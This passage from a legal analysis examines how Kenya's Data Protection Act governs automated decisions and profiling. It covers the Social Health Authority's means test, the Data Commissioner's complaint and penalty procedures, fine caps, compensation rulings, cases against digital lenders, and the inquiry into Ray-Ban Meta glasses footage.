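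Genga overlooks regulation 22 in the criticism about explanations. The point about sensitive data is stronger, although the Act covers any data "revealing" health status, and ODPC accepts that inferences can themselves be sensitive. Under regulation 36, fair processing includes eliminating "any discrimination", whether or not a human is involved. It would therefore apply to partly automated decisions such as the recruiters' ranked shortlist, even though regulation 22 probably would not. The Data Commissioner could also add disability to the list of sensitive data under section 47, a power that Genga says had not been used.

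Genga recognises that stricter protection would create a difficulty, because an organisation can't check whether its model disadvantages disabled people unless it knows who they are. Genga suggests that section 45 might allow such audits but notes that the section doesn't mention them. Regulation 22 strengthens the case because it requires controllers to remove discriminatory effects, and section 45 permits processing that is necessary for a controller's obligations. Section 46 would still limit who may handle health data, so a lender might need an outside auditor bound by professional secrecy.

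### Profiling without a decision

Profiling can affect people without leading to a decision that section 35 covers. For example, a lender might rank former customers by how likely they are to borrow again and send offers to those at the top. Under section 36, people can object to the processing of their data unless the controller has a compelling legitimate interest that overrides theirs, or needs the data for a legal claim. The controller has fourteen days to comply with an objection and can't charge for it.

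Regulation 8 makes the right to object absolute for direct marketing, including the profiling behind it. The former customers can therefore stop the ranking without giving a reason. Someone who objects to fraud monitoring is likely to fail, but the lender must explain its refusal and mention the right to complain to the Data Commissioner. The guidance note understates the right to object to marketing, because it allows compelling grounds to defeat an objection to profiling and doesn't mention the absolute rule. Regulation 13 prohibits profiling of children related to direct marketing, even if nobody objects.

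### Means-testing for health insurance

The state's best-documented automated assessment sets health insurance contributions. The Social Health Authority, which replaced the old national insurer in October 2024, takes 2.75 percent of gross pay from salaried workers. For other households, it estimates income from a questionnaire and charges 2.75 percent of the estimate, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month. A guide republished by allAfrica in November 2026 describes the questionnaire as still in use and gives the authority's count of 12.6 million principal members from the informal sector by the end of March.

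The questions cover details such as the type of toilet, the roof material and whether the household owns a radio. For *Hiding Behind AI*, Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues (2026) used government data and access-to-information requests to reconstruct how the authority designed the test. They found that it systematically overcharged the poorest households and undercharged the wealthiest. Consultants who worked on the system had also judged it inequitable. The authority did not respond to the reporters' questions.

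Section 35 appears to apply, whether the model is called AI or a formula. Volunteers help people fill in the form, but the model determines what a household must pay. The authority could hardly rely on consent or contract, because the law requires every Kenyan to register. It would have to argue that a law authorises the decision, and the government's publication of the formula in the Kenya Gazette in March 2024 gives that argument some support. But the exception also requires the authorising law to lay down suitable safeguards, which a formula alone does not provide. Much would depend on whether the health insurance rules give households an adequate way to contest the figure.

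Even with that exception, households would be entitled to written notice and a new decision on request, unless the authority qualified for the Act's public-interest exemption. Publishing the formula probably doesn't satisfy regulation 22 either. As Mukami and colleagues observe, the mathematical notation makes the formula hard to understand, and a street hawker would learn little from it. The right to correct data wouldn't help a family that answered every question truthfully and still received an inflated estimate. Such a family would need a person to review its actual earnings.

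The authority already faces litigation. Capital News' *High Court Transfers SHA Constitutional Petition to Milimani Division* (2026) reports that a judge moved one constitutional petition in June to the court division where similar matters were pending.

### The lack of rulings

There seems to be no published ruling on section 35 yet. Genga wrote in 2025 that no court had tested it. Web searches for High Court judgments on the section, and for determinations on it or on automated loan refusals, found none. The searches did not cover Kenya Law's own database or the full list of determinations by the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, so a ruling may exist. The judgments they returned dealt with other matters, such as consent in the Worldcoin case (Kenya Law, 2025), and the determinations against lenders concerned how lenders contact people. In the Office's *Anderson Waithaka Maina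 versus Payablu Credit T/A Tumacash Limited* (2026), for instance, a man complained that a lender had contacted him about a loan he had no part in.

One likely reason is that people don't know they have the right. Section 29 requires organisations to inform people of their rights under section 26, which does not include the right in section 35. Vellum's *Revisiting the Data Protection Act, 2019* describes a draft amendment bill that would add protection from automated decisions to the Act's list of rights. Vellum argues that the Act doesn't yet formally recognise this protection as an enforceable right, which is doubtful, since under section 35 every data subject "has a right" to it. The bill might be more useful for its effect on privacy notices. If it put the right into section 26 and left section 29 unchanged, a loan app would have to tell applicants about the right before collecting their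 data.

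## Complaints, investigations and penalties

A loan applicant whose lender refuses to review an automated decision can complain to the Data Commissioner. Complaints about flawed scoring models follow the same procedure as complaints about nuisance text messages.

### Making a complaint

In Kenya Law's text of the Act, section 56 lets a data subject complain orally or in writing. Section 9 also lets the Commissioner act on a third party's complaint, so a consumer group could report a lender without first finding a rejected loan applicant.

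It is less clear whether a company can complain. In *Gichuhi & 2 others v Data Protection Commissioner* (2023), the High Court of Kenya reasoned that companies cannot, because they are not data subjects. Yet the court declared in one of its orders that a "person" under section 56(2), which covers how to lodge a complaint, includes companies. A business would be safer complaining through an affected individual.

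The Office first checks that a complaint falls within its mandate, as Kassait explained in allAfrica's *Kassait* (2026). It then notifies the organisation, which has twenty-one days to respond with evidence. The Commissioner can decide the complaint even if the organisation does not respond. The Office must also promote negotiation, mediation or conciliation before it formally decides a complaint, according to the law firm CM Advocates' *Legal Boundaries of Data Commissioner’s Enforcement Powers* (2025).

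Section 57 allows the Commissioner to demand documents and electronic records in readable form. In a dispute over a refused loan, these could include the applicant's score, the data behind it and the lender's tests of the model. The Commissioner can enter premises with a court warrant and ask a court to preserve data that might be lost.

The Commissioner must conclude a complaint within ninety days. Allen Gichuhi and Charles Wamae, partners in a law firm, complained in July 2022 that a former employee had shared client documents. The Office dismissed their complaint about 170 days later. The High Court held that the decision was void because the Commissioner had lost jurisdiction on the ninetieth day, and that delay by the complainants could not extend the period. The court ordered the Office to reopen the complaint and finish within thirty days.

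The deadline protects complainants from a slow regulator, but it can also deprive them of a win, because a lender that loses after the deadline can ask the court to quash the decision. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner sometimes works close to the limit. In the Tumacash case, it received the complaint on 10 December 2025, wrote to the lender on 21 January and decided on 11 March, apparently one day late. In *Peter Macharia Waithira versus LOLC Kenya Microfinance Bank Limited*, the Office took sixty days to notify the bank and decided on day eighty-nine. Once the bank's twenty-one days had passed, the Office had little more than a week left, which may be enough time to decide a dispute about a Facebook post but not to test a credit model.

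### From determination to penalty

If the Commissioner upholds a complaint, the determination states the remedy, which may be an enforcement notice. The notice must identify the breach, set out the steps required and allow at least twenty-one days to take them. It might require a loan app to stop reading contact lists, complete a missing impact assessment or give an applicant the review that section 35 requires.

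A penalty notice imposes an administrative fine. Section 62 does not require a prior enforcement notice, although in the best-documented cases the Office had already issued one and was dissatisfied with the response. The Commissioner must consider the gravity of the breach, whether it was intentional, any previous failures, the organisation's cooperation and any financial gain. Kassait also mentioned the number of people affected, a factor that would count against a lender that had used a faulty model on thousands of applicants.

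Fines, compensation and criminal penalties are separate, and one breach can lead to all three.

| Sanction | Who imposes it | Who receives the money | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative fine | Data Commissioner | The Office | KSh 5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower |
| Compensation | Data Commissioner in practice, though the power is in doubt | The person harmed | None stated in the Act |
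| Sentence for ignoring an enforcement notice or obstructing the Commissioner | Criminal court | The state | KSh 5 million, two years in prison, or both |
| Sentence for offences with no specific penalty | Criminal court | The state | KSh 3 million, ten years in prison, or both |

The Commissioner can recommend a prosecution but cannot convict anyone. In the LOLC case, the bank had posted images of a former worker on Facebook and did not answer the Office's letter. The Commissioner ordered it to erase the images and recommended prosecuting its directors for obstruction. Tumacash had ignored a similar letter a few weeks earlier but received only an enforcement notice. The Tumacash complainant had asked for compensation for distress, but the Commissioner awarded none and did not explain why.

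### The cap on fines

Under section 63, the maximum fine for a business is KSh 5 million or 1 percent of its turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is lower. A firm with a turnover of KSh 100 million can therefore be fined at most KSh 1 million. The maximum reaches KSh 5 million at a turnover of KSh 500 million and stays there for larger firms, so a firm with a turnover of KSh 10 billion can be fined at most 0.05 percent of its turnover. Under the European Union's data protection law, the maximum is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover.

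Such a fine is a minor expense for a large AI company. The Commissioner might be able to issue separate notices for separate breaches, because section 63 sets the maximum "in relation to an infringement of a provision". But even ten maximum fines would total only 0.5 percent of the KSh 10 billion firm's turnover.

The cap matters more to small firms, and the Office has disputed how it applies to them. In *Mulla Pride Limited v Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* (High Court of Kenya, 2025), a digital lender that the Office had fined KSh 2.975 million argued that an "undertaking" in section 63 means a business, so the 1 percent limit applied to it. In its written response, the Office took the word to mean a promise and said the lender had not given one. At the hearing, the Office's lawyer argued that the KSh 5 million limit applies unless a firm proves that it is a business and what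 its turnover was.

The lender's reading of "undertaking" is surely right, since a promise cannot have an annual turnover. The Office has a stronger argument on proof, because the firm holds its own accounts. The fine was within the cap only if Mulla Pride's turnover was at least KSh 297.5 million, and the judgment does not give its turnover. The judge did not settle the point, because the lender should have appealed instead of filing a constitutional petition. A small firm under investigation would benefit from submitting its accounts early.

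Other orders can harm a large company far more than a fine. The Commissioner can cancel a registration, which makes it unlawful for an organisation that must register to keep processing personal data. Section 49 allows her to suspend data transfers abroad, which could shut down a service that runs on a foreign cloud. After a conviction, a court can also order the forfeiture of equipment used in the offence. Worldcoin's operators had to erase the biometric data they had collected, which was a greater loss for a company building an iris database than a fine of KSh 5 million.

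### Compensation

Under section 65, anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the Act is entitled to compensation, including for distress without financial loss. The controller is liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the Act places on processors or acted outside the controller's instructions.

An AI system can make the same error about thousands of people. If 1,000 borrowers each proved damage worth KSh 300,000, the lender would owe KSh 300 million, sixty times the maximum fine. So far, people have mostly complained individually or in small groups.

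A High Court judgment of November 2026 has cast doubt on the Commissioner's power to award compensation. *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award* (Rijo, 2026) describes a patient who undressed for an ultrasound and then saw a camera pointing at the examination table. Police later obtained the recorder, but the footage from her visit had been overwritten. The Commissioner ordered the clinic to pay her KSh 1.25 million. Justice W.F. Andayi set the award aside because the Office had decided the complaint without a hearing, and sent the complaint back to the Office for a rehearing on 21 January 2027. The order to remove the camera still stands.

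The judge also observed that section 65 creates a right to compensation without saying who decides whether someone suffered damage. The Commissioner's power to order payment comes from a 2021 regulation, and the judge left its validity to a separate case in which the Attorney General could be heard.

The Office could argue that the Act aims to give people "rights and remedies", and that section 9 lets the Commissioner do whatever is necessary for the Office's functions. But the Act expressly empowers her to fine, not to award compensation, and section 71 limits regulations to putting the Act into effect. The case against the regulation is probably stronger. If a court struck it down, people would keep their right to compensation under section 65 but might have to sue to enforce it, which few would do over a refused loan of 20,000 shillings.

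### The enforcement record

Dawan Africa's *ODPC issues 184 compensation orders to data protection complainants* (2026) gives the latest official totals, from January 2026: 9,061 complaints, 357 determinations, 134 enforcement notices, 20 penalty notices, 184 compensation orders and 84 disputes resolved through mediation and similar methods. Only about 4 percent of complaints had led to a determination.

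The ODPC reported in its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) that it had resolved 7,497 of 7,611 complaints by the end of May 2025. Determinations and mediated settlements accounted for only 299 of these. The form does not explain how the other 7,198 ended, so the high resolution rate gives little indication of how many complainants got a remedy. The Office had also recommended 20 prosecutions.

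Between that report and January 2026, the Office issued 50 more compensation orders but only one more penalty notice. Nation's *Ferdinand Omanyala among Kenyans awarded millions for data protection breach in 2025* puts the compensation awarded in 2025 at more than KSh 30 million. Complainants may not have received all of it, because organisations can appeal.

The Office issued its first penalty notice in December 2022, against the phone company Oppo Kenya. According to ODPC's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner Issues a Penalty Notice* (2022), Oppo had used a person's photograph in its Instagram stories without consent. The Office issued an enforcement notice on 3 November. Oppo then failed to produce a data protection policy, a policy on the commercial use of personal data or proof of an internal complaints procedure. On 21 December the Office fined Oppo the maximum of KSh 5 million,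 which the Office valued at about 41,000 US dollars.

In September 2023 the Office fined Mulla Pride and two other organisations a total of KSh 9.375 million. The largest fine, about KSh 4.5 million, went to a school. In an awards entry, the Office cited these cases as evidence that it adjusts penalties to the sector and the breach. But Mulla Pride complained in court that the Office fined organisations different amounts for similar breaches, and that nobody outside the Office knew the criteria.

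### Cases against digital lenders

Mulla Pride ran the loan apps KeCredit and FairKash. Complainants told the Office that the apps had improperly accessed their phones, sent harassing messages to their contacts and demanded repayment of loans they had never taken or had already settled. The company said it was training staff and would soon introduce a way to verify referees, the people borrowers name as contacts. The Office found that the company had not sufficiently proved these claims.

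Credit Watch, another lender, used three people's data for debt recovery without their consent. The Commissioner awarded each of them KSh 300,000, and the High Court dismissed the company's appeal in November 2024, according to a case summary by MZIZI Africa. The Commissioner also ordered Premier Credit to pay KSh 700,000 to a man who received incessant promotional messages from its sales agents, but the High Court allowed the company's appeal in June 2025 because of serious flaws in the Office's process, MZIZI Africa reports.

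These cases concerned contact lists, consent, debt collection and marketing, and none examined a scoring model. People notice these practices because they receive calls, but a rejected applicant sees only the refusal and not the scoring behind it.

Proof would also be harder in a scoring case. Vellum's *Unauthorised marketing, consent violations top ODPC 2024 Determinations report* describes a man who received so many calls that he switched off his phone. He said the lender Lemon Cash was calling about a loan he had not taken, but he could not prove it. The lender denied investigators access to its systems, and the Office dismissed the complaint. This is a troubling precedent for AI because the lender nearly always holds the evidence about a model. The Office could have recommended a prosecution for obstruction before letting the lender benefit from its refusal.

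### How the courts have reviewed the Commissioner

The parties have thirty days to appeal a determination to the High Court. The *Mulla Pride* judgment treats an appeal under section 64 as the normal route even for complaints about an unfair process. The *Nutrihealth* judgment distinguishes challenges to the regulations themselves. The High Court of Kenya (2024) held that applicants whose complaints the Office had refused to admit needed the court's permission before they could seek judicial review.

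The Office has often lost on procedure. According to DataHub Africa, it had to rehear a complaint against Miguel Ventures, which had posted a woman's images on social media, because the Office had breached the company's right to twenty-one days to respond. In the Metropolis Star Lab case, the Commissioner awarded KSh 250,000 each to two people who had received marketing messages after trying to opt out. CM Advocates report that the High Court found the process unfair in June 2025. The Office had run a forensic audit of one complainant's phone without telling the company, had not shared its reports and had no evidence that it had tried mediation.

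Under that ruling, if the Office tested a lender's model in response to a complaint, it would have to show the lender the results and consider its reply, all within the ninety days. An investigation on the Commissioner's own initiative may be more suitable, since section 56(5) sets the deadline only for complaints.

Courts have also disagreed with the Office on substance. The Office ordered Wananchi Group to delete a customer's data and pay compensation, but the High Court found that the contract was still active because the customer had not returned the company's equipment, as MZIZI Africa explains. Regus Kenya, which rents out office space, received the maximum fine after a complaint about spam. MZIZI Africa's *Regus Kenya Limited vs. Office of Data Protection Commissioner & James Ndungo* reports that in September 2025 the High Court upheld the notices but halved the fine to KSh 2.5 million,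 because it considered the maximum excessive for a first offender. The company had objected that the penalty came eighteen months after the complaint. That result is hard to reconcile with *Gichuhi* unless the deadline covers only the decision on the complaint, not a later penalty.

### The Ray-Ban Meta glasses

The Office's most important AI investigation since Worldcoin concerns the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have a built-in camera and AI assistant. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that workers in Nairobi were labelling footage from the glasses to help train Meta's AI. The workers said the footage showed people undressing and using the toilet. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan advocacy organisation, petitioned the Office on 6 March, and the Office confirmed an inquiry on 31 March.

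The Act should cover a Nairobi labelling company even if the person in the video is in Stockholm. How far the Act covers Meta depends on whether Meta counts as established in Kenya. If it doesn't, the Act would cover Meta's use of footage of a passer-by in Nairobi, but probably not of the person in Stockholm.

The inquiry also raises the question of consent, because a partner or passer-by in the footage has not accepted Meta's terms, even if the wearer may have. Meta might rely on its legitimate interests, though that would be difficult to defend for video of someone in a bathroom. Footage that reveals a person's health or sexual orientation would also have to meet the stricter rules for sensitive data. Rijo (2026), in *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*, reports that Hamburg's data protection regulator considered similar issues under European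 law and found that neither consent nor legitimate interests could justify using the data for AI training. A technical examination found no active facial recognition in the glasses. The regulator's finding on consent and legitimate interests does not bind Kenya, but section 30 of the Act contains the same two grounds.

The person in Stockholm might be unable to get compensation for any harm from either company under the Act. Section 65 would not make the labelling company pay if it had followed Meta's instructions and met its own duties as a processor. That would leave a claim against Meta, but the Act might not cover Meta's handling of that footage. The person would probably do better under European law.

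The Office does not appear to have published a finding by early December 2026. The ninety-day deadline passed on 4 June if the Office treated the petition as an ordinary complaint, but the Act sets no deadline for an inquiry the Office opens on its own initiative. A fine would be trivial for Meta, but an order to stop labelling such footage in Kenya would force it to change how it works there.

### Staff and money

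Current figures for the Office's staff, budget and collected fines do not seem to be readily available. The Office's annual report must include financial statements and an account of anything that hinders its work, so the information should exist. If each of the 20 penalty notices carried a single fine, the total imposed could not exceed KSh 100 million, and the actual total is lower because several fines were below the maximum.

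Fines are payable to the Office itself, which could tempt an underfunded regulator to impose more of them. There is little sign that this has happened, since the Office issued only one new penalty notice between May 2025 and January 2026.

Indirect evidence suggests that the Office is stretched. It received about six complaints a day over those eight months. In the Mulla Pride case, the Office told the court that it had not handled earlier complaints about digital lenders because the ninety days had passed. When it audited 40 digital lenders in 2022, only 18 had sent documents by the deadline.
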